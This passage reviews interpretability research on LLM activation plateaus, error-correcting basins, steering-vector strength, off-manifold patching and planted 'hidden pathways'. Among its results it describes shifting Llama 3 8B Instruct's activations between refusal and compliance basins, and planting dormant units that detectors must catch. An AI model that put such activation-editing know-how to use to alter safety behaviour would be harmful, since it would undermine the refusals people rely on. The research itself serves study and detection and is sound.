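Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found the first evidence in GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, they took the last token's activation near the start of the smallest GPT-2 model, rotated it in a random direction at constant norm, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, the probabilities began to change immediately. The region around a natural activation where the probabilities barely change is called an *activation plateau*.

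Heimersheim and Mendel tested a theory about how features interfere with each other in a model that stores more of them than it has dimensions. To compute with these features, the model has to suppress the interference, and researchers call this suppression *error correction*. The model could, for instance, ignore any feature whose strength is below a threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 10 typically has a component of only about 0.16 along any one feature's direction, so a threshold of 1 would remove nearly all of its effect, while a vector of the same length along a single feature's direction would be well above the threshold. The theory predicts that random changes affect a model's output less than equally large changes to a real feature. They found that moving towards another natural activation affected the output at a shorter distance than moving randomly, but Heimersheim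 later wrote that the choice of baseline might largely explain this.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's, and measured how the last layer's activation changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as its last word, the last layer's activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then stayed almost constant. Between two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions and similar prompts share one. The plots show the change relative to its final size, which may be small, so a steady change is compatible with a shared region.

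On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper with training, and it was almost absent in randomly initialised models. The main tests used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The jump builds up gradually over the layers. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) recorded every layer of GPT-2 Large while moving between two prompts that differed only in the last token. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the feedforward outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus, so they don't require normalisation.

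The sharpness depended mainly on the number of layers between the edit and the measurement. An edit early in the model should therefore behave more like a switch, with little effect below some strength and a large effect above it. The effect of a late edit should grow more gradually with strength, since few layers remain to undo or complete it.

### Some directions leave the plateau sooner

Steering vectors do not point in random directions, so the 40 degrees for random rotations may overstate how strong they need to be. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) compared single concept directions, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. They computed each direction as a difference of means, rotated activations towards it after layer 2 without changing their norm, and measured how much the activations at the second-to-last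 layer changed. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation for which the median change over 30 prompts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of concept directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that the less responsive direction can produce.

Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone, and α the angle for a mixture, where φ sets the proportions. They fit

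$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If p is 2, the boundary of the plateau is an ellipse in these coordinates, and the model responds to mixtures of the two concept directions in the same way as to the directions themselves. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further before the output changes. The median p was 2.30 over 318 pairs of concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, and 2.02 for random directions. It was also 2.02 for the strictest control, the average difference between randomly paired activations, which shares the covariance of natural activations but has no common concept. Concept directions also had p above 2 in five other models.

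The difference is consistent but small. If both directions have the same plateau-breaking angle, the formula for an equal mixture reduces to

$$\sin\alpha = 2^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\sin\alpha_1.$$

With p = 2.3, the sine of the angle has to be only about 5% larger for the mixture than for either direction alone, compared with 41% if the model had a completely independent threshold for each concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their concept directions are imperfect estimates, which would lower p. In a small network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones. In preliminary experiments, some directions also had a high p but did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone does not identify a feature.

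Plateaus could also occur because natural activations lie on a curved set and later layers pull activations that are slightly off the set back to it. So we can't use plateaus to tell whether the activations form basins or lie on a curved set.

### Whether later layers cancel an edit

A plateau in the output does not show whether later layers cancelled the edit by adding its negative, or left it in the residual stream and added much longer vectors.

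*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a steering vector is injected, the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited streams returns towards 1 over later layers. Growing norms could produce this without any cancellation. For example, if an edit of length 5 is at right angles to a stream of norm 10, the cosine similarity is 0.89. If later layers increase the norm of the shared part of the stream to 40 and leave the edit unchanged, the similarity rises to 0.99. The paper also reports that the difference between the two streams, projected onto the injected vector, decays exponentially. This is stronger evidence of cancellation because growth alone cannot shrink that projection, so later layers must be writing something that opposes the edit.

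Layers also oppose each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the vectors from adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. If two such vectors have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart mostly added perpendicular or similar vectors.

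To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, researchers multiplied the earlier layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. The later layer's opposition to that output grew almost linearly with the factor. When they removed the output entirely, the later layer in some cases wrote a vector in the same direction, which partly replaced it.

They then calculated how the next layer responds to a small added vector. If its response along that vector is λ times the vector, then 1 + λ times the vector remains. Among the fifty directions most prominent in the previous layer's output, λ clustered around −1, where the next layer removes the direction completely, and 0.5, where it strengthens the direction by half. However, these fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the output's variance, and λ doesn't measure anything the layer writes at right angles to the added vector.

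Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs high strengths because it has to overcome opposition between adjacent layers, and that researchers could choose directions that the next layer does not cancel. They did not test either idea by steering. This opposition cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it.

How activations respond to larger displacements depends on the layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to other points in the space of their leading principal components. Activations that were moved in the middle layers returned towards the average path through the model, but those moved at the first or penultimate layer often ended up far from it.

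### A circle through an activation

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give the most detailed account of basins. Their basic tool is a circle of constant norm. Given an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it, the circle is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\left(\frac{x}{\|x\|}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right).$$

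At θ = 0 this is the original activation, and at 180 degrees it is the opposite vector. They pass every point on the circle through a block f of one or more layers, which gives a closed output curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They then measure two quantities along it:

$$\text{norm growth} = \frac{\|\eta(\theta)\|}{\|\gamma(\theta)\|}, \qquad \text{speed} = \left\|\frac{d\eta}{d\theta}\right\|.$$

Speed is the distance the output moves per unit of rotation. Where speed is low, the block leaves neighbouring points closer together than it does elsewhere on the circle, though not always closer than they were in the input.

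In most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, norm growth was modest around natural activations and much higher further along the circle. Some early and late layers were exceptions. In several layers, the natural activation itself was at a small peak in the middle of the low region. For these plots, all preceding text except the marker at the start was removed to isolate the feedforward layers. Norm-growth profiles with the full text were similar.

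They compared natural activations with three artificial kinds. The first has random directions and realistic norms. The second, *shuffled*, takes each entry from a different natural activation. The third, *Gaussian*, is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as natural activations. The Gaussian control is the most informative because effective rank depends only on covariance, so any measurement of span would give the same result for natural and Gaussian activations.

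The layers nevertheless treat them differently. Gaussian and shuffled activations also lie in a region of low norm growth, but not on the small peak, and many layers make them shorter. If c is the vector that the block adds, shortening requires

$$2x^\top c + \|c\|^2 < 0,$$

so c has to point partly against x, which is very unlikely for unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions. The artificial activations' norm growth approached the natural rate as they passed through more layers. Dilution by later outputs could explain some of this, but not the initial shortening.

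A threshold on norm growth separates natural from Gaussian activations well. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen artificial one, where 0.5 is chance. The last column uses the barrier between two activations.

| Model | Norm growth, median layer | Norm growth, best layer | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
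| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.83 | 0.965 | 0.938 |

The best-layer values slightly overstate how well the method works, because Finlayson and colleagues chose the layer using the same 128 activations. In Qwen, the value falls to 0.62 at layer 4 and to chance at the last layer.

### Barriers between activations

Natural and artificial activations differ in how speed varies along a circle through two of them, not in the speed at a single activation. For natural pairs, speed is low near each activation and peaks between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a *velocity barrier*. Artificial pairs usually share one low-speed region without a barrier. Since the distance along the output curve is the speed added up over the rotation, a barrier means that much of the change in output happens over a short stretch of the rotation, like the jump between two plateaus.

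They extended the circle to a sphere passing through three activations and mapped how much the layers stretch each part of its surface. Natural activations occupied neighbouring basins within one hemisphere. Such maps also showed separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. While the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in the compliance basin, often with a shallower refusal basin nearby. Moving only the first answer token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and the activations of later tokens also fell into that basin.

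This demonstration shows that one well-placed edit can replace weaker edits at every token. It is weaker evidence that the basin holds later activations in place, because once the answer begins with a refusal, the text itself leads the model to keep refusing. It is also a single example rather than a measured success rate.

### Choosing the strength for each token

Finlayson and colleagues tested their account quantitatively by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. Their steering vector was the difference between the average layer-16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. As they rotated an English activation in this direction, the speed through layers 16 to 19 was low in two regions. The model's most likely next token was English in the first region and Chinese in the second.

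They used this pattern to set the strength of the edit for each token:

1. Find the low-speed region that contains the unedited activation.
2. Look for other minima in the steering direction, and choose the strength that places the activation at the deepest one, up to a maximum strength.
3. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, leave the activation alone, since the output is usually already Chinese.
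4. If there is no other minimum, use a fixed strength tuned in advance. This happened for less than 0.5% of tokens.

The comparison uses 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of general web text. The researchers tuned the fixed strength on 1,000 other activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the model's most likely next token was Chinese or not Chinese. Punctuation and other tokens that belong to no language count as neither.

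| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Chosen by basin | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Best for each token | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

Choosing the strength by basin works better than the tuned fixed strength in every column, and the differences are statistically significant. On FineWeb, it reduces non-Chinese tokens from 8.18% to 6.61%, a relative reduction of 19%, compared with only 6% on Wikipedia. The total probability on Chinese and non-Chinese tokens follows the same pattern.

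Most of the improvement over the untuned vector still comes from tuning one strength for all tokens. On FineWeb, that tuning alone reduces non-Chinese output by 10.6 points, and the basin method reduces it by another 1.6. The fixed strength worked better on FineWeb than on the Wikipedia text it was tuned for, so the basin method's larger gain on FineWeb is not explained by a fixed strength failing in a new context.

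The last row shows the result of trying many strengths for each token and keeping the one with the least non-Chinese output, which requires information that no practical method would have. The basin method closes about 37% of the gap between the fixed strength and this limit on FineWeb, but only 9% on Wikipedia. Either the basins don't fully predict the best strength, or some of the gap comes from picking the best of many results.

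Simpler rules might do as well. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the edit to each activation's norm:

$$y = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}.$$

Aparin and Gaintseva's matched addition goes further and brings every activation to the same cosine with s. Both rules adapt to the activation without examining any later layers. Finlayson and colleagues don't compare their method with either rule, so part of its gain could come from adjusting for norm or starting angle. Their method still needs a steering direction, a choice of layers, a maximum strength and a tuned fallback, although they call it parameter-free. It also takes a lot of compute, since testing 36 angles through four layers would require 144 layer evaluations per token in a model with only 32 layers.

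The test measures only the script of the next token. An edit that produced meaningless Chinese characters would get a perfect score, so the results do not show that the text stays coherent or keeps its meaning. There is good evidence that basins help set the strength of one edit in one model, but little evidence beyond that, because no one has yet repeated the comparison on full responses or on other behaviours.

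### Thresholds that differ between prompts

If basins have fairly sharp boundaries, a weak edit may have no lasting effect, and a strong one may carry the activation past the intended basin. The distance to the boundary depends on where the activation starts, so the right strength varies with context even if the right direction stays the same. The language experiment fits this, since one vector worked in most contexts but the best strength varied. Some tokens, mainly those in the middle of a word, did not become Chinese at any strength.

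Averaging over prompts could explain why Xu and colleagues found an almost linear response at low strength, even though a plateau with sharp boundaries should keep the response flat at first. Suppose the effect on each prompt jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between strengths of 0 and 2. The average effect then rises in a straight line, although no single prompt responds that way. Raising the strength would make the edit work on more prompts without making it work better on each. Plotting response curves for individual prompts would test this explanation.

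A model can also recover from an edit by writing new text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did this only 3.8% of the time, and smaller models did it less often. Because this recovery happens over several tokens, an analysis of only how later layers process one activation would not predict it.

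Basins and curves may also describe the geometry at different scales. Finlayson and colleagues measured barriers between randomly chosen activations, which usually come from unrelated text. They expect a more complicated picture for the same word in slightly different contexts, where activations may form a smooth, low-dimensional set. If so, an edit from English to Chinese would have to cross a barrier, while a small change in a quantity such as a character count could follow a curve within a single basin.

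## When an edit leaves the range of natural activations

Adding enough of any fixed vector will push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. One of the main disagreements about editing is whether this matters. The edited activation probably should look natural if activations lie on curves or in basins, but it does not have to if the direction of an edit determines its effect.

An unnatural activation can make the model write worse text. It can also make the model give the answer the researcher expected, but through a computation it never performs on ordinary inputs, which leads the researcher to a false conclusion about how the model works. The second problem can occur even when the text is fluent, so each problem needs its own evidence.

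### How common edits leave the natural range

Grant and colleagues start with a geometric argument about patching. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and that a patch takes the first coordinate from a source point u and keeps the second coordinate of a target point v. The patched point is (u₁, v₂), and its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt2\, r.$$

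A source at (r, 0) and a target at (0, r) reach this limit, because the patched point is (r, r). Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex sets without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

The proof shows that some patches leave the disc, but there may be few of them, or they may land only slightly outside it. If source and target are random points spread evenly over the disc, about 9% of patches end up outside. In a 4,096-dimensional ball, swapping half of the coordinates puts about half of all patches outside, but usually by less than 1% of the radius.

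Grant and colleagues therefore also measured real edits, using mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoder reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In another Llama-based model, they tested *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which subspace to patch. They compared edited and natural activations by the average distance that the points of one set would have to move to coincide with the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Even mean-difference patching produced a visibly different cloud of activations, because adding a constant moves a cloud's centre without changing its shape.

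### Harmless differences

If a later weight matrix W maps a displacement v to zero, then W(x + v) = Wx, so adding v doesn't affect anything computed from that product. Grant and colleagues extend this to whole stacks of layers, calling v *behaviourally null* if adding it to any of the natural activations under study leaves the output unchanged.

An unnatural combination of feature values can also be harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one feature, which is usually large and positive when a second feature is large. Patching in a small positive value for the first feature while the second is large produces a pair of values that never occurs in ordinary text, but the sign doesn't change, so the output stays the same.

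Few directions in the residual stream are likely to have no effect at all on the model's output, since Wang and colleagues needed nearly all of the stream's principal components to restore the model's accuracy. Small displacements from a natural activation may still have little effect because the output barely changes within the plateau around it, but this no longer holds past the plateau's edge.

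### A correct answer from an unused unit

Grant and colleagues show the harmful case in a small network with three units. For an activation h with four entries, the units compute

$$a_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$a_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad a_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

If the three values add up to more than zero, the network answers "class A". Each class has two natural activations, and the difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show what happens when this vector is added to the activations of class B:

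| Activation | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the intended answer, but one works through a₃, which is zero for every natural activation, while the other works through a₁, as a natural member of class A does. Grant and colleagues call a unit such as a₃ part of a *hidden pathway*.

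Distance does not distinguish the two edits, since both edited activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting edited activations onto the region between the natural activations of class A, and note that a₃ then becomes inactive and the answer is no longer A. But both edited activations project to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is zero, so the projection also cancels the edit that used the ordinary unit. That point is the mean of class A, but the network does not classify it as A, so an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural.

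A hidden pathway can also matter to someone who only wants to change behaviour. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the edit that activates a₃, the network still answers A when the context number is 0.5, but answers C when it is 0.9. No natural activation would produce C at 0.9. They call this a *dormant behavioural change*, because tests at 0.5 would not reveal it.

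### The patching illusion

A patch can also succeed by combining two directions that would do nothing separately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Let n be a direction along which source and target differ but to which later layers do not respond. Let m be a *dormant* direction, along which natural activations do not vary, although later layers would respond if they did. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Patching along v = (n + m)/√2 gives

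$$y = x + v\,v^\top(x_{\mathrm{src}} - x) = x + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(n + m),$$

where Δ is the difference between source and target along n. The patch has moved the activation by Δ/2 along m, so the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the model stores the variable along v. Yet patching n alone has no effect, patching m alone has no effect, and patching the whole plane that contains both has no effect either.

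Wu and colleagues replied that the illusion may not be common in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, cite this reply for the alternative explanation that the genuine signal extends beyond a few principal directions. If so, an unexpected direction may work because it carries part of that signal. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a real model because nobody knows in advance which successful patches used the normal mechanism.

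### Planting a wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen get around this by adding hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Their tasks are choosing "is" or "are" after a noun phrase and choosing "he" or "she". Each planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u^\top \tilde x - b),$$

where x̃ is the normalised input to a later feedforward sublayer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of uᵀx̃ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, but an edit that pushes the later layer a little beyond its usual range activates it.

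Every configuration contains 24 such units. In some configurations, the units write directly to the output, and in others they drive either one or 64 existing neurons. The hardest version spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual. For example, if two neurons always have equal values between −1 and 1, the pair (1, −1) never occurs, though each value is ordinary.

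Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million edits, including whole-activation patches, difference-of-means edits at many strengths, and DAS. They counted an edit as a success by the wrong mechanism if it gave the intended answer but the answer reverted when they switched off the planted units.

Several of the detectors they scored measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Their own detector, *hidden-pathway contribution*, examines the later layers instead. It restricts every later feedforward neuron they analysed to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

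$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\ell)\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural lead}},$$

where ℓ is the difference in logits between the two possible answers. If a typical lead is 4, and an edit produces a lead of 5 that falls to 1 under the restriction, the contribution is 1.

The table gives the range of AUROC values across models and tasks for picking out wrong-mechanism successes among all successes, where 0.5 is chance.

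| Detector | Single neurons leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a flat fit to nearby natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of the off-manifold part (Grant and colleagues' algorithm) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance from natural activations in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
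| Hidden-pathway contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projecting later layers onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The plain distances are often worse than chance at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism ones tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. This is partly due to their design, since they set the thresholds just beyond the natural range and included edits at up to five times the usual strength. Distance could do better if real hidden pathways need a much larger push. The result still shows that a short distance doesn't make an edit trustworthy.

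The high scores for hidden-pathway contribution are also partly due to the experiment's design. Restricting a neuron that is always inactive in natural runs switches it off, which is almost what Liu and Chen do to obtain the correct labels. They therefore treat the combination-only pathways as the real test. On those pathways, the detector does well on some tasks and fails on others, and none of the methods works reliably for "he" or "she" in Qwen.

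A separate test on a small synthetic network measured false alarms. With thresholds low enough to catch 90% of harmful edits, the site distances also flagged 93 to 100% of edits that differed only in directions the network ignores. Grant and colleagues' algorithm flagged 4% of these edits, and hidden-pathway contribution flagged none.

### Do real edits use hidden pathways?

A method that searches for effective edits tends to find hidden pathways when they exist. With planted pathways visible in single neurons, 81 to 100% of DAS's successful edits on "he" or "she" worked mostly through those pathways. For "is" or "are", where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen. A high success rate for a learned subspace is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses that subspace.

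In unmodified models, though, Liu and Chen found few signs of the problem. For whole-activation patches, differences of means and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. They also prevented DAS from using both the direction it would normally choose and the leading principal component. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still succeeded in 24 to 33% of cases, and none of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This supports Wu and colleagues' position, since the signal seems to spread over more directions than the search excluded.

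The exception was Qwen, where 49 of 154 restricted successes on "is" or "are" depended on neurons outside their range. Liu and Chen call these candidates, because without planted units they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of activations. The test covers only feedforward neurons at the final token. Wrong mechanisms may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, or the test may miss most of them.

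### A model of how output quality declines

For output quality, Xu and colleagues offer a quantitative account called *validity decay*. They assume that activations for inputs the model handles well lie near some low-dimensional set, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this set. As the strength m of an edit grows, the average reliability D falls from near 1 towards 0. For positive m, they write it as

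$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}.$$

Here m₊ is the strength at which the edited activation is closest to the set, L₊ determines how far it can go before reliability drops, and p₊ determines how steeply reliability then falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The log-odds of the intended concept and of a good answer are then

$$\text{concept} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{quality} = \beta' D(m) + b'.$$

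While D is near 1, the concept's log-odds rise linearly with slope α. At large m, αmD(m) is proportional to m^(1 − 2p₊), so the log-odds level off at α√L₊ + b if p₊ is 1/2 and fall back towards b if p₊ is larger. Quality has no term that grows with m, because Xu and colleagues assume that the edit is perpendicular to the direction that determines answer quality.

The formulas fit well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the quality curve is a smooth hump, and the formula fitted to it has up to eight parameters. Xu and colleagues never measure the distance to the natural set. They infer it from the decline in quality that it is meant to explain, so a good fit can't show that distance causes the decline.

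Predicting new data is a better test. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them to test questions, the R² for quality stayed at 0.96 or higher for trained steering vectors. For direct weight changes, R² was sometimes negative, meaning the curve predicted worse than the average would. In Qwen it reached −3.07 on the *AxBench* concepts, which had only eight test questions each. A weight edit also changes each activation differently, so a single curve for all inputs may fit poorly.

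The measure of quality is also narrow. For each question, Xu and colleagues add up the probabilities the model gives to two prepared answers, one with the concept and one without. If an edit made the model write an equally good answer in different words, both probabilities could fall, and this would count as damage.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy is an extra term in the training of DAS. For every edit, they average the natural activations that have the values the edit is supposed to produce. With ŷ as the edited activation and c as this average, the term is

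$$\tfrac12\|\hat y - c\|^2 - \tfrac12\,\frac{\hat y^\top c}{\|\hat y\|\,\|c\|}.$$

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. Using an average as the target is a weakness, since in their own three-unit network the average of class A isn't a working example of class A. They also acknowledge that the term reduces harmless differences along with harmful ones and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

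Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the edit. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on easily visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they restricted the search to exclude the genuine direction, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways despite the penalty.

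A cheaper option is to flag suspicious patches after the fact. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), includes a check based on the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(y) = \sqrt{(y - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y - \mu)},$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. This counts a displacement in units of the usual spread in its direction, so a small step along a nearly dormant direction can register as large. The library labels a distant patch harmless if it barely changes the score and harmful if it changes it a lot.

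A successful patch is supposed to change the score, so this rule would label nearly every distant one harmful, whichever mechanism it used. Mahalanobis distance also doesn't reveal gaps inside a curved set. For points spread evenly around a circle, every natural point has a distance of √2 within the plane, while the empty centre has a distance of zero. An activation halfway along a straight edit across the weekday circle would therefore look more typical than the days themselves.

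### Projection with a generative model

A generative model can learn the shape of the natural distribution without assuming that it is flat or elliptical. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layers of two Llama models. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic activations in small steps. To repair an edited activation z (after standardising each entry), they mix it with noise ε,

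$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad t = 0.5,$$

and let the diffusion model remove the noise in about 20 steps. More noise gives the model more freedom to correct the activation, but also erases more of the edit and of the original context.

As a check, they put unedited activations through this process and back into Llama 8B. Llama's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The diffusion model's samples still differ from real activations. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, its samples for Llama 8B were 5.9 from the real activations, while two samples of real activations were 2.6 apart.

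In tests with 500 sparse autoencoder directions and three personality traits, the repair strengthened the intended concept at the same fluency. In a sentiment test on the smaller Llama, results also improved as the diffusion model's training compute grew. These findings are the most direct evidence that some of the damage from steering comes from unnatural activations, because the repair starts from the same steering vectors and changes only the resulting activations.

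Luo and colleagues find that the repair helps most when steering is very strong, with a steering vector longer than the average activation. Adding a vector as long as the activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%. Their examples of an "evil" persona with and without the repair are matched at a fluency score of 34 out of 100, and both are hard to follow. Some of the benefit could come from restoring the activation to a normal length, and a comparison with plain rescaling would help to settle this.

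The diffusion model for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters, so running it for 20 steps takes about eight times as much computation per token as the language model itself. It also treats each token separately, so it can return an activation that would be natural in some other text but is wrong for the current one.

### When distance is a useful warning

As a single steering vector is strengthened, distance from natural activations is a reasonable guide to output quality, because distance and damage both eventually grow. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the link is partly causal. Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that outputs halfway along straight paths between weekdays or ages are less natural than those along the curve is consistent with this. But greater distance doesn't always mean worse output, even when distance is measured by norm alone. In Aparin and Gaintseva's strongest rotations,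 lengthening activations beyond their natural norm lowered perplexity.

Distance is much less useful for comparing edits in different directions. A displacement of 10 may do nothing if later layers don't respond to its direction, while a displacement of 1 along a dormant direction may change the answer. Even a distance of zero isn't enough to support a claim about mechanism. Patching in a whole activation from another prompt gives a natural vector at that token, but later layers combine it with tokens from a text in which it never occurred. The later layers are therefore worth examining even when the distance is small, and especially when it is large.

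Some evidence suggests that distance also predicts whether an edit works on new cases. Grant and colleagues trained DAS on some classes of a synthetic task and tested it on others. The further the edited activations were from natural ones during training, the lower the success rate on the new classes, and distance explained 73% of the variation in success rate. But only two of that task's dimensions carried information about the class, whereas an edit to a language model can go wrong in thousands of directions.

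## Whether a steering vector transfers to a new context

The distance between an edited activation and natural activations is at best an indirect guide to whether a steering vector will transfer. The vector's effect depends on how later layers respond to it, and that response can differ between contexts even when the edited activation is close to natural ones in both.

### The effect of a small edit in two contexts

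Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of the activation x at the edited layer, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. For a small edit v,

$$F(x+v) - F(x) \approx J(x)\,v,$$

where J(x), the *Jacobian*, is the matrix of derivatives of F at x. Each row belongs to one output, such as the logit of one word. An edit transfers from activation x_A to activation x_B if J(x_A)v and J(x_B)v agree on the outputs that matter for the behaviour. If only one number matters, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", its gradient g(x) is enough, and the condition becomes

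$$g(x_A)^\top v \approx g(x_B)^\top v.$$

The Jacobian can change a great deal between the two contexts, as long as its product with v stays about the same.

Steering vectors are often too long for this approximation, but a similar formula is exact:

$$F(x+v) - F(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+tv)\,v\;dt.$$

For a long steering vector to transfer, the Jacobian averaged along the whole step has to agree in the two contexts. Comparing the Jacobians only at the starting points isn't enough, because on an activation plateau the Jacobian may be close to zero at the start even though a longer step changes the output completely.

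A vector can fail to transfer for several reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| What differs in the new context | Consequence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The activation's norm | The same edit has a larger or smaller effect | Scale v by each activation's norm and see whether the difference disappears |
| The activation's place on a curve | The concept needs a different change, as when the Monday-to-Tuesday vector meets a Friday | Keep the sentence and change only the concept's starting value |
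| The response of later layers | The same change to the same activation has another effect | Patch one activation into both prompts and add the same v |
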